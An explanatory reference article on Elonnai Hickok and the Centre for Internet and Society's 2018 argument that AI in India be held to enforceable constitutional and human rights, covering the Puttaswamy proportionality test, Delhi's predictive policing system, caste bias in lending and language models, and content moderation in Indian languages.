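# Elonnai Hickok on human rights and AI governance in India and the Global South

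## Who is Elonnai Hickok, and what was she responding to?

Elonnai Hickok is a researcher on technology policy and, since 2022, managing director of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics working on technology and human rights. In 2018, at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit research organisation, she and several colleagues argued that India should hold artificial intelligence to rights that people can enforce, above all the rights in the country's own constitution. They doubted that industry could be left to regulate itself by values of its own choosing. (Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who works on neighbouring questions, is a different person.)

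### From surveillance law to AI

Hickok studied international development and political science at the University of Toronto and came to AI through her work on privacy. At the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), she led the work on privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity and became chief operating officer, according to *Elonnai Hickok*, her speaker's page for the 2018 international conference of privacy commissioners. The same page mentions her writing on DNA profiling, the identification of people from genetic samples. CIS's list of her posts has two items on an Indian DNA bill in August 2017, then pieces on privacy principles, a future privacy law and the CLOUD Act, an American statute about police access to data held by technology companies. The first item on AI is from April 2018. That background shows in the AI papers, where the state's demand for personal data is a constant concern.

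While at CIS, she also co-chaired the labour and economy working group of the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and civil society organisations to which CIS belonged, and sat on GNI's board as an alternate member for the non-governmental organisations. In November 2020, after serving as CIS's chief operating officer, she joined GNI's academic members as an independent expert (Global Network Initiative, *Elonnai Hickok Joins GNI’s Academic Constituency*, 2020). She was also a nonresident scholar in the technology and international affairs programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, but has since left, according to its profile of her, *Elonnai Hickok*.

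The Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced her appointment as managing director on 24 September 2022 in *GNI Welcomes New Additions to Staff* (2022), and its staff page, *Team*, still gave her that title in November 2026. She also belongs to an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. GNI's work on AI has grown since her appointment. In November 2026 it held a forum meant to bring the "AI safety" and human rights communities into conversation, and Anjum (2026), in *Event Resources*, describes these communities as too often separate.

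### What India was planning in 2018

Two government roadmaps for AI appeared in India within a few months of each other. A task force set up by the Ministry of Commerce and Industry reported first, in March 2018, and picked out ten domains for AI, technology for disabled people among them. The second and more ambitious document came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* was a discussion paper of 115 pages, and it named five sectors in which AI would do most for social welfare:

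- health care
- agriculture
- education
- smart cities and infrastructure
- smart mobility and transport

NITI Aayog wanted India to do research as well as buy products. It proposed one set of centres for basic research and another for applied work, with seed money of 200 to 500 crore rupees (two to five billion) for each applied centre, and a national marketplace where firms could trade data and models. It also wanted India to be the "garage" for emerging economies, where developers would work out AI systems that other poor countries could then adopt. It suggested that cities use a sophisticated surveillance system and software to track people's activity on social media, in the name of public safety.

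In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed the strategy as a step forward but objected to much of it, including the idea of India as a test-bed. They objected partly because India had no comprehensive privacy statute. The closest law, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, did not cover the public sector, so it did not apply to the police forces and welfare offices most likely to be using AI on citizens.

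In the summer of 2018 a committee under Justice Srikrishna released a draft data protection bill to replace the existing rules. The draft broadly followed the European Union's data protection regulation, but it let the government process personal data without consent for any "function of state". It also omitted the rights to have an automated decision explained and to opt out of such decisions in defined circumstances, both of which bear directly on AI. Neither roadmap took a clear position on regulating AI. So the CIS authors were writing when the government had plans and some money for AI but had not yet settled the rules, and they hoped to influence those rules before the systems arrived.

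### The CIS studies and who wrote them

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) had begun mapping AI in four parts of the Indian economy: health care, banking and finance, manufacturing, and governance. In each, it studied what AI was in use and how people talked about it, who was developing and regulating it, what effects it had or might have, and what made policy difficult. Google India paid for the research, according to CIS's *Artificial Intelligence in India*. The related policy writing hardly reads as advocacy for the funder, though, since Abraham and colleagues warned specifically against over-reliance on industry self-regulation. CIS released the studies as drafts, and in June 2018 it removed the interview quotations from the banking study because it was still confirming them.

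The governance study matters most here because it deals with the state's power over individuals. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, Basu and Hickok (2018) looked at law enforcement, education, defence, everyday government functions, and decisions by judges. They distinguished AI, which they said replaces the brain, from automation, which replaces the muscles. They counted a system as AI only if it learns and can be used in making decisions, and treated a machine that repeats a fixed task as automation.

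Basu and Hickok relied on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles for facts about India, and supplemented these with a round table in March 2018 and a conference session in June. They said they hoped to add more first-hand information later. The pages on policing show the weakness of such sources. They repeat a forecast from a September 2017 newspaper story that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018. The report came out in September 2018 but still presents this as a forecast. Press coverage like this is decent evidence of what officials hoped to do, but much poorer evidence of whether the police ever got a system or what it did once they had it.

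Basu and Hickok found that AI in Indian government was mostly "on the horizon". States differed considerably, with Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka apparently ahead in education and agriculture. Private firms were building most of the technology. Much of what Indian officials were discussing was already in use in the United States, Britain or China, so Basu and Hickok gave a lot of space to foreign experience, hoping India could avoid problems other countries had already met. This was sensible given how little there was to study in India, but it means that many of the harms in the report are American and that the argument for India is largely based on what might happen there.

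*AI in India* (Sinha, Hickok and Basu, 2018), a general policy paper published on 5 September, grew out of the sector studies and the two responses to government. Hickok is a co-author of all the texts below.

| Text | Named authors |
|---|---|
| Health care study | Paul, Hickok, Sinha, Tiwari |
| Banking and finance study | Goudarzi, Hickok, Sinha |
| Governance study | Basu, Hickok |
| Response to the AI Task Force | Hickok, Mohandas, Barooah |
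| Response to NITI Aayog | Abraham, Hickok, Sinha, Barooah, Mohandas, Bidare, Dasgupta, Ramachandran, Kumar |
| Policy agenda | Sinha, Hickok, Basu |

Other people also contributed to the two-author governance study. Shweta Mohandas and Anamika Kundu mapped the organisations active in the field, and Amber Sinha, Pranav M B and Vishnu Ramachandran edited the text.

The bylines don't show who drafted which passage, so it would be wrong to quote a sentence from these papers as Hickok's own opinion, but she did put her name to the argument repeatedly, with different co-authors. The list of her posts doesn't settle who wrote what, because it shows the three-author policy agenda under her name alone. The agenda also shouldn't be taken as the official view of CIS. According to a notice at the foot of the page where Sinha and colleagues published it, the opinions are those of the individual authors,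 and CIS does not subscribe to them unless the opposite is stated or can reasonably be inferred.

Hickok speaks for herself in the Global Network Initiative's *Interview with GNI Managing Director Elonnai Hickok* (2025). She describes a shift among governments towards security and national sovereignty, particularly over AI, and says she is excited about GNI's work documenting government interventions in AI and their effect on human rights. She also speaks of continuing gaps in evidence and expertise from the "Global Majority", a term that overlaps heavily with the Global South. These are recognisably the concerns of 2018, but the interview is a short review of GNI's year and does not restate the legal argument.

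### Principles, constitutional rights and human rights

That argument depends on a distinction that people tend to blur in everyday talk about "responsible AI". A company's ethics principles, a constitution and a human rights treaty may all mention privacy and fairness, sometimes in nearly the same words, but they differ in who owes the duty and in what an injured person can do when somebody breaks it.

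Suppose a city police force licenses face-recognition software, the software wrongly matches a man to a suspect's photograph, and officers detain him. The firm that sold the software has published voluntary ethics principles that promise fairness. The man can complain to the firm, which may correct the problem to protect its reputation. If it doesn't, he can't take it to court on the basis of the principles alone, and the firm is free to rewrite them later.

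He has stronger legal protection against the police. Part III of the Indian Constitution contains the fundamental rights, which courts can enforce against the state. They include equality before the law (Article 14), freedom of speech (Article 19), and life and personal liberty (Article 21). Article 21 allows the state to take away liberty by a "procedure established by law", and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Maneka Gandhi* (1978) that procedure must not be arbitrary, unfair or unreasonable. The decision brought due process, the requirement of fair and lawful procedures that a person can challenge, into a constitution whose text never uses the phrase. Sinha and colleagues treat the government as bound by all of these rights whenever it exercises a public function, with or without AI. It is far less certain that the rights bind the software firm, because judicial discourse on whether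 they apply between private parties is, in Basu and Hickok's words, "fractured at best".

An international human right, by contrast, comes from a treaty or another international standard, and it binds a state that has accepted it whatever that state's domestic law says. India is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Article 17 forbids "arbitrary" or "unlawful" interference with privacy. Basu and Hickok conclude from UN guidance on the article that a law permitting surveillance should be public, pursue a legitimate aim, state its limits precisely and provide a remedy against abuse. The detained man could cite all of this, and UN bodies could criticise India for ignoring it, but they could not order his release. International law mostly gives outsiders a common standard for judging both national laws and individual police operations.

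That measure is only now acquiring text specifically about AI. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote. According to Yuval Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, it was the Council's first on the subject. In 2018 the CIS authors had to reason from general rights, including the right to privacy that India's Supreme Court had just recognised.

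### Puttaswamy and the proportionality test

On 24 August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Puttaswamy v Union of India* that the Constitution protects privacy. According to a case note by Inforrm (2017), a British blog on media law, the main joint judgment held that the right emerges primarily from Article 21 and is not absolute. The state may interfere with privacy if it meets the requirements of legality, a legitimate aim and proportionality.

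*Puttaswamy* mattered for AI because India had no privacy statute covering the public sector. The ruling gave citizens a legal ground to challenge the government's use of their data. It also gave the CIS authors a test that was already Indian law, so they didn't need to borrow one from Europe.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three requirements to pin down. A year later a majority of the Court divided it into stages, when it ruled on the statute behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Put together with the other two requirements, the whole test has five steps. Take a police force that wants to run face recognition on every camera in a railway station:

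1. **Legality.** There must be a law that permits the interference. A purchase order for the software is not one.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The force must be pursuing a proper public purpose. Finding abducted children would qualify; keeping a file on government critics would be very hard to defend.
3. **Suitability.** The measure must actually be capable of serving that purpose. If the software rarely matches a face correctly, the case for it fails here, however serious the crime.
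4. **Necessity.** No measure that is equally effective may restrict the right less. If officers could find the same children by searching footage after a report comes in, scanning every passenger all day fails.
5. **Balancing.** The effect on the people whose right is at stake must not be disproportionate to what the measure achieves.

The sequence is useful because a court can stop at the first failure. If no law authorises the cameras, for example, nobody needs to argue about their accuracy.

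Basu and Hickok published their report less than two weeks before the Aadhaar ruling, and their summary of the test is looser. They describe proportionality as a rational link between the purpose of an invasion of privacy and the means used, which covers suitability but not the two steps after it. Elsewhere in the report, they ask for data collection by "the least intrusive means possible", which is close to the necessity step.

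How much the test protects anyone depends on how strictly judges apply it. In the Aadhaar case, the majority found that the scheme passed every stage of the proportionality test. Those judges weighed privacy against other fundamental rights, to food, shelter and employment, that the scheme was supposed to serve. The later stages also depend on facts, such as how often a system errs and which alternatives would have worked as well. The department that bought the system or the firm that built it usually holds those facts and seldom includes them in public announcements.

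## Why does she hold that ethics principles are not enough?

Hickok and her co-authors argued for enforceable rights without asking India to drop AI ethics. Their case is spread across the response to NITI Aayog, the policy agenda and the governance study, and its parts fit together fairly well, with one gap.

### From self-regulation to redress

Abraham and colleagues warn about self-regulation because India has no robust industry governance bodies and self-imposed rules are of doubtful strength. These reasons are connected, since a code of conduct needs someone outside the firm to investigate and penalise breaches. They point instead to co-regulation, in which industry drafts binding standards and a privacy commissioner approves and enforces them. In industry's favour, Sinha and colleagues found start-ups that anonymised the data they received even though India had no formal rules on anonymisation.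 But practice varied between firms, so customers could not count on it.

Better enforcement would answer that complaint, but not a second one about the moral reasoning behind ethics principles. In a passage on fairness, Abraham and colleagues say it can be argued that Google's AI principles are consequentialist, meaning that they rest on weighing a system's costs and benefits, whereas a human rights approach "may be more deontological in nature". On a deontological view, some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good. Suppose a camera network prevents a hundred thefts a year and leads police to detain one innocent passenger. Someone weighing costs and benefits might accept the detention because the network prevents so many thefts, but a deontologist would say that preventing them does not override the passenger's claim against being detained.

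The authors hedge this contrast twice and use it to illustrate how definitions of fairness differ, so it gives little support to the argument that ethics principles are not enough. The proportionality test blurs the contrast further, because its last step also weighs gains against losses. Rights mostly add a required order and put the burden on the state, which must satisfy the earlier steps before any weighing begins.

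The state still has its duties under Part III of the Constitution when it buys software from a company. Basu and Hickok cite a 2002 Supreme Court decision for the rule that the state can be responsible for an act under its financial, functional or administrative control. They conclude that any government role in developing or deploying a system opens that system to scrutiny under all the fundamental rights. Because the vendor usually owns the source code, they want government contracts to hold the developer to transparency and constitutional standards.

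Abraham and colleagues found NITI Aayog's strategy "completely silent" on redress. Basu and Hickok hold that everyone affected by state action should be able to challenge it in court, and they see two ways AI can make this harder. Even the developer may be unable to explain how the system reached a decision, and the private firm may hold most of the technical information while its legal obligations remain unclear.

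The worry about self-regulation is mainly about companies, but the constitutional duty falls on the state. A private bank that scores borrowers with AI may not be bound by Part III. For such cases Sinha and colleagues turn to legislation on data protection, discrimination, competition and consumer protection, much of which India still had to write. The argument was therefore strongest for police forces and welfare offices, where enforceable rights already existed.

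### What changes for four rights

Privacy is hard to protect because a system can reveal a great deal by combining records that each reveal little. Basu and Hickok discuss *United States v Jones*, in which American police had tracked a suspect for 28 days. Five Supreme Court justices thought that long-term monitoring of a person's public movements might count as a search, even though anyone could have watched each journey. Basu and Hickok ask India to consider the same problem of aggregation, which a promise to protect each dataset would not address.

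Equality law already has a test for classifying people under Article 14, which requires an intelligible difference between those inside a group and those outside it, and a rational connection between that difference and the purpose of the classification. This test applies easily to software that sorts people into clusters. A neutral-looking category can still do harm, as when a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for religion or caste. Basu and Hickok therefore also rely on indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule falls disproportionately on a protected group. The Delhi High Court explicitly read that idea into the Constitution in a 2018 case against Northern Railway.

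Surveillance can also restrict speech, because people who expect cameras and social media monitoring may censor themselves. This was part of the objection to NITI Aayog's plans for smart cities. Abraham and colleagues added that watching everyone conflicts with due process and the criminal-law principle that police need reasonable suspicion.

Due process requires an official to consider the case at hand, and an official who simply adopts a program's score has arguably stopped doing so. Basu and Hickok apply this idea to the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not inspect the proprietary program and that his score was based on the behaviour of groups. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check his own questionnaire answers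 and the public records used for the score, and that group inferences would be a problem only if they were the sole basis for the sentence. Having an enforceable right did not change Loomis's sentence, but it got him a reasoned answer from a court, which a company's ethics code would not have done.

### The tools proposed in 2018

Abraham and colleagues recommend human rights impact assessments for all autonomous AI. They also want the public to be able to audit AI that the government uses, particularly where it affects fundamental rights. In some cases they would require access to the source code, because an explanation of a system's output can't settle every question about it.

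Sinha and colleagues borrow their scheme for algorithmic impact assessments from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. The department assesses its own system, outside researchers review it, and the government notifies the public of both and invites comments. The government must also pay special attention to vulnerable communities who may not be able to speak up in this process. Sinha and colleagues want all of these parts together, which makes sense because a self-assessment without outside review is close to self-regulation.

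A more detailed checklist, ALGO-CARE, came from Oswald and colleagues' 2018 study of a risk tool used by police in Durham, England. The CIS authors adopted its eight criteria and added a preference for open-source code in government.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Advisory | The output informs human discretion and does not replace it |
| Lawful | The purpose, the data and the effect on individuals satisfy necessity, proportionality and data minimisation |
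| Granularity | Users consider what the data mean, what is missing and what the system infers |
| Ownership | Intellectual property does not stop a third party from examining the system for a court case |
| Challengeable | People can contest the results |
| Accuracy | The design includes checks on accuracy |
| Responsible | Users consider wider ethical principles and human dignity |
| Explainable | People can interpret how the system works |

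These texts keep ethics alongside rights, as the "responsible" criterion shows. Abraham and colleagues object only to using ethics as a substitute for law, and they also want technical institutions to teach ethics and ethicists to take part in research on fairness.

Sinha and colleagues would set stricter or looser rules for a system depending on what it models, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, and who uses it. Software that predicts human behaviour needs more oversight than software that predicts the weather, a robot soldier needs more than a program that plans a pupil's lessons, and a tool for police needs more than weather alerts for farmers. The sorting is rough, since they list traffic congestion as a "natural" phenomenon even though it results from human behaviour. Predictive policing still calls for strict rules on all three grounds.

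Two of the proposals fit poorly with the rest. The authors suggest a standing committee to review public-sector algorithms but leave open how anyone would enforce its findings, which is the same weakness they see in self-regulation. They also relay Oswald and colleagues' idea of "experimental proportionality". A court reviews a new system before its effects are known and gives the public body the benefit of the doubt if it can show a legitimate aim and a plausible link between the system and that aim. The court holds a second hearing within a fixed time, once there are data. This lets useful systems start, but the people the police try them on bear the risk in the meantime, which fits poorly with the complaint that NITI Aayog would make Indians into test subjects.

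### A worked case: Delhi's crime map

Delhi Police and a research institute of India's space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) in 2015, according to *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, a survey by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. Basu and Hickok, working from press reports, describe software that plots calls to the police emergency number on satellite images and uses a clustering algorithm to find "hotspots". At the time, officers were producing maps every 15 days. The police also planned to identify gangs in particular areas and to analyse data on criminals, victims and witnesses who had been near a crime.

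The best evidence on how this worked in practice comes from Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, who published *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* in 2020. They identified historical, representational and measurement bias, which are roughly old prejudice in the records, groups that appear too often or too seldom, and errors in recording. Narayan describes her 2017 fieldwork in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*. Call-takers told her that people in "posh areas" did not ring the emergency number and that poor people were always fighting. They also sorted calls into types of crime, using a location database that served temporary settlements badly. When she pointed out to one policeman that his maps showed no crime in supposedly dangerous "Muslim areas", he replied that the residents went elsewhere to steal.

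It is hard to establish whether CMAPS is steering patrols today. In *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026), who worked with Delhi Police on a different model, write that the force has still not fully exploited prediction. They learned from the police that patrol allocations change little from week to week. SFLC.in reports that authorities have frequently refused requests for information about predictive policing systems, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions. Official interest continues. At a conference in July 2026, a senior police official described AI as moving the police from responding to crimes to preventing them, according to IANS's *AI is transforming policing from reactive to preventive, say experts* (2026).

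Basu and Hickok do not apply the proportionality test to CMAPS. The application below is this reference's own and concerns the system as they described it in 2018.

The test applies only where there is an interference with a right. A map of past robberies identifies nobody, so a privacy claim against it would be weak, and residents of a "hotspot" might have a stronger case arguing unequal treatment. Analysing data about individual witnesses and victims, however, clearly engages the right to privacy.

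Basu and Hickok cite no law written for CMAPS. General powers to prevent crime may well be enough to justify counting robberies by street, but they are a much weaker legal basis for combining databases about individuals, because a law that permits surveillance should set precise limits.

Preventing robbery is a legitimate aim, provided the police keep to it. In 2018, Delhi Police got a court's approval to use face recognition to trace missing children. SFLC.in cites news reports that the force later used the software to screen crowds at protests. That system was separate from CMAPS, but its reported use at protests is a good reason to set the permitted uses of CMAPS in advance.

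Whether predictive policing is suitable is a closer question than its critics sometimes allow. Sriram and colleagues found that their model's accuracy held up across all the weeks they forecast, so emergency calls do help predict where the next ones will come from. Victims make these calls, which weakens the feedback loop in which patrols find more crime wherever commanders send them. Calls also capture much more than formal complaints do, since police estimate that fewer than 15% of street-crime calls end in one. But the data still depend on who calls and what the call-taker writes down. Sriram and colleagues also found that the likely locations can change every week, in which case a map redrawn every 15 days would often be out of date. A correct forecast also does not by itself prevent a robbery, and Basu and Hickok knew of no Indian study of how criminals respond.

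The more intrusive parts of CMAPS look weakest at the necessity step. The historical data in the newer model consist of the date, time and place of each call. If that is enough to position patrol cars, the police do not need data about witnesses for the same purpose. They might need it to investigate a particular crime, but they would have to justify it for that crime. Even in the leaner model, a court should examine the feature that lets officers add their own knowledge to the forecast. Sriram and colleagues tested this with simulated inputs and expect it to improve predictions, but real inputs might sometimes contain beliefs like those Narayan recorded.

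The remaining test is balancing, where the police would need to show how many crimes the system prevented and how many extra stops it brought to poor neighbourhoods. Nobody has published either figure. On what is known, a system that only mapped places and had outside audits could probably pass, but analysing individuals would probably fail the legality or necessity test. Under experimental proportionality, a court might have excused the missing figures in 2015, but after eleven years it could fairly insist on them.

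### Objections and replies

An engineer might complain that none of this helps with the design of a system. Suppose two districts have 100 street corners each, and next week robberies will happen at 40 corners in the first and 10 in the second. The software catches 80% of these in both districts and wrongly flags 10% of the safe corners in both, so it looks even-handed. Yet 32 of its 38 warnings are right in the first district, and only 8 of 17 in the second. Police in the second district will spend more than half their extra patrols on corners where no robbery was going to happen. The engineer cannot tell from Article 14 whether to equalise the error rates or the reliability of the warnings. Basu and Hickok concede that no bright-line rule can settle fairness in advance. They propose contextual rules for designers and an independent body that can judge the results afterwards. This only partly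 answers the engineer, but "fairness" in a company's principles is no more precise than Article 14, and no court builds up decisions about what it means.

Rights also conflict. Checking whether a system disadvantages a caste may require data on caste, which people have good reason to keep private. Protecting a robbery victim can conflict with protecting a neighbour whom police keep stopping. Proportionality gives judges a method for resolving such conflicts, though careful judges can apply it and still disagree. It has an advantage over an internal ethics review because the losing side hears the reasons and can usually appeal.

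The objection about groups is harder to meet. A hotspot map burdens a whole neighbourhood, but individual residents may be unable to prove that the map, rather than an officer's hunch, led to a particular stop. Basu and Hickok acknowledge that the people affected are often those whom courts and administrators already disregard. Claims of indirect discrimination help because a claimant can point to a pattern across a group, and Indian courts hear public interest cases that one person brings on behalf of many. SFLC.in mentions one now before the Telangana High Court, against a police face-matching app. But such claimants need figures on the pattern, which the police hold, so they cannot use the right without public audits and impact assessments.

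Finally, a company can change its ethics principles in an afternoon, but changing or enforcing the law can take longer. Indian courts have a vast backlog, and Basu and Hickok admit that a technology may have changed by the time a court rules. They recommend alternative dispute resolution alongside the courts. Abraham and colleagues suggest amending existing sectoral rules, which often takes less time than writing new ones.

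Ben Wagner, a researcher who has argued that ethics can serve as an escape from regulation, gives a reason to distrust how quickly ethics frameworks can be produced. He told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that many of them have no clear institutions behind them. A firm or ministry can publish a framework quickly because it commits nobody to much, and can then use it as grounds for putting off a law. Wagner would still take a framework seriously if it had outside participation, outside oversight, transparent decisions and a list of standards that was not arbitrary, though he holds that "ethics don't substitute fundamental rights". Those conditions take time to meet, so a framework that satisfied him would lose much of its speed advantage over legislation.

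## Do systems and rules made in the West work in India?

Many of the examples in the CIS papers came from abroad, as did some of the data used to build Indian products. India had an open data policy in 2018 but no comprehensive open datasets across sectors. Sinha and colleagues found that start-ups therefore often built their prototypes on American and European data. Because the people in those datasets differ from the product's intended users, the firm then has to retrain its model on Indian data. Sinha and colleagues thought this mismatch mattered most in health, employment and finance.

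They recommended training medical AI on Indian patients and developing voice recognition for India's many languages. This should make systems more accurate, but Indian records also reflect prejudices in Indian society. Abraham and colleagues criticised NITI Aayog for not dealing with biased historical data in India, and they rejected the idea that a system corrects itself as it trains on more data. They listed tools missing from the strategy, including discrimination impact assessments and investigations by a privacy regulator.

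### Caste and gender in the 2018 papers

These papers contain surprisingly little about caste. Abraham and colleagues do not mention it. Sinha and colleagues name it once in the policy agenda, in a list with race, religion and gender, when they warn that lenders could get round anti-discrimination law by using an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy. They want "disparate impact" rules against such indirect discrimination but do not work out what those rules would require for caste.

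Basu and Hickok describe three points at which bias can enter: incomplete or inaccurate training data, the processing that turns a vague question such as a person's "risk" into a number, and an official's reading of that number. They mention caste once in this discussion, when they cite a Supreme Court judgment against discrimination by caste, creed, religion or political belief. Their fullest example is from the United States, where heavier patrols in poor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods produce data that exaggerate crime by the residents. In their Indian example, the national crime bureau counts only the principal offence in each police report, so its figures miss other offences from the same incident. Basu and Hickok do not ask whether the missing offences are related to the victim's caste.

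Gender gets somewhat more attention. Both papers propose training for women and sexual minorities, who are under-represented in the technology sector, partly in the hope that a more varied workforce will build better algorithms. Basu and Hickok also want government datasets to include people officials have so far disregarded. They report that Eric Loomis objected to the use of gender in his risk score, and that the Wisconsin court replied that gender made the score more accurate, which also benefited him. They don't discuss whether an Indian court should accept that argument.

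In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues drew on 36 interviews and a study of how people in India talk about algorithms. They concluded that the usual methods for making algorithms fair rest on Western assumptions, such as the assumption that data about people are reliable. They also warned that adapting a model's fairness tests to Indian groups could be merely cosmetic, because the people who build models are so far removed from the communities those models harm.

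### How a lender can discriminate without recording caste

In the lending example, suppose 1,000 people apply. Half are Dalits, members of castes once treated as "untouchable", and the application form does not ask about caste. Because of old patterns of segregation, 400 of the 500 Dalits live in the east of the city and 400 of the 500 other applicants live in the west. In the lender's records, 12% of borrowers from the east have defaulted, compared with 6% from the west. The lender's software approves only applicants from areas with a default rate below 10%. Assume too that, within each area, people of every caste repay equally well.

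| | Dalit applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the east, refused | 400 | 100 |
| Live in the west, approved | 100 | 400 |
| Would repay a loan | 446 | 464 |
| Would repay, but refused | 352 (79%) | 88 (19%) |

The lender refuses 79% of the Dalits who would have repaid, compared with 19% of the others who would have. Its default figures are correct, so cleaner data would not help. Deleting the neighbourhood column might not help either, because the software could recover much the same pattern from surnames or schools. Judging each applicant on their own repayment record would be fairer to reliable borrowers in the east, though people whom banks have always refused have no such record. Because the lender never recorded caste, it can't produce this table and may believe that it treats everyone alike.

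### Tests of language models

Language models can also pick up on indirect signs of identity. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with short stories about two people. Each story leaves out the fact needed to answer a question, such as which person is the criminal, so the correct answer is "unknown". One version of the story states each person's group, while the other gives only a cue, such as wearing a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins.

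Their bias score combines how often a model guesses with how far its guesses lean toward the stereotype. Suppose a model is given 100 of these questions and answers "unknown" to 40, follows the stereotype on 45 and goes against it on 15. Of its 60 guesses, 45 follow the stereotype, which gives 2 × 45/60 − 1 = 0.5. It guessed on 60% of the questions, so its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A score of 0 means no lean either way, and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time.

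The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.05 when the story named the groups and 0.31 when it gave only cues. The same models nearly always answered correctly when the cues were meaningless, such as owning a blue pen, so the question format did not cause the guessing. Caste was by far the worst category, averaging 0.60, with a high of 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Several models were biased even when the story stated the caste. Of the three closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste cues and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 0.15. When Vedula and colleagues added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the open models' overall average fell to 0.06, but their average for caste was still 0.23.

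Vedula and colleagues rank gender as the least affected category and note that it is also the most studied. Yet Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B all scored above 0.3 on gender cues, well above the averages for religion (0.11) and region (0.15). The category's low ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will score low on gender.

Only ten annotators in India checked the caste cues, compared with 100 people for the rest. Most of the models are small or fairly old, and the closed ones answered only 600 questions each. A stereotyped answer to a puzzle also does not show that a bank's software would refuse a loan. Still, the large gap between caste and everything else suggests that developers have trained their models to be careful about the groups that Western researchers worry about most.

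*IndiCASA* (2025) has models write freely about Indian life and scores the text from 0 to 100 for bias on caste, religion, disability, gender and class, because fixed answers can hide prejudices that open writing reveals. Vedula and colleagues prefer fixed answers because free text has to be judged, and the judge may be biased too. In *AMBEDKAR* (2025), DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, leaned towards dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias and under-represented Valmikis and Chamars. Some of that test's examples are debatable. One completion presented as harmful names the Kshatriyas as India's nobility "by virtue of their physical power", which is close to how a history textbook might describe the traditional caste order. The researchers tried to reduce caste bias in models including OpenHathi, from an Indian company, so building a model in India does not remove the problem.

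### Extreme speech and under-served languages

Content moderation depends even more on local knowledge. AI4Dignity, a project at LMU Munich funded by the European Research Council, studied "extreme speech" in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. According to the Center for Digital Dignity's *artificial intelligence and extreme speech*, its organisers wanted a moderation tool that did more than search for keywords, and people with local knowledge to classify the posts. Hickok was the project's policy consultant and took part in an individual capacity, according to her profile at the Center, *Elonnai Hickok*.

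For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), thirteen accredited fact-checkers, four of them in India, gathered and labelled posts from 2020 and 2021. They chose their own sources, searching social media, Telegram groups and direct messages. This made good use of their knowledge, but the dataset cannot show how common extreme speech is. Fact-checkers also do not necessarily belong to the communities under attack.

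Labelling was hard even for people who knew the country well. In a paper on the project published by the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, one Indian fact-checker describes a problem from Kerala. Members of a communist party there often post attacks on a right-wing group that is a numerical minority in the state, and it is hard to say whether these posts count as "exclusionary extreme speech" against a minority. A labeller can't decide from the words alone, because the answer depends on who holds power, and a minority in one state may belong to a much stronger movement nationally.

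Software also performed poorly. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, built on the project's work and found "severe limitations" in how well existing machine learning methods keep up with hateful language. According to Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, they found that Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, rated toxic posts in Hindi and Swahili too low and was more accurate on similar posts in English and German. A platform that removed everything above a fixed score would therefore leave more abuse online in Hindi than in English.

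Hickok is named second of seven authors on the project's policy brief, *AI, Extreme Speech and the Challenges of Online Content Moderation* (2021). In it, Udupa, Hickok and colleagues argued for moderation that takes account of context and is built around human collaboration. They recommended that companies and governments regularly consult communities and use what they learn when developing their systems. They also called for support for ways of identifying extreme speech that are independent of companies and governments. Independence matters because a government that defines extreme speech can label its critics extreme. Hickok made a related case under her own name in Scroll.in's *Extreme speech online* series. According to her article's headline, any regulation of online speech in India must protect free speech and privacy.

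A platform can consult a community and then ignore it, so the brief's main recommendation has the same weakness that Hickok and her colleagues had found in self-regulation. The project's team also released instructions for running labelling events and advised United Nations peace operations on repeating the process in under-served languages, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

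Later work helps explain why the tools are so poor. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 specialists who work on harmful content or language tools, six of them on Tamil. Tamil builds long words from a single root, and software designed around English often cuts them in the wrong place. It reduces one word for a body part, common in sexual harassment, to the root for "sprout", and so misses the abuse. Tools for collecting posts also mistake Indian languages typed in Latin letters for English. The specialists saw companies' behavior as part of the problem, as well as a shortage of data. Platforms have the posts but have closed off researchers' access to them, and some small firms said that large companies wanted their tools only if they were free. Interviews like these are good evidence about causes but don't measure how often moderation fails.

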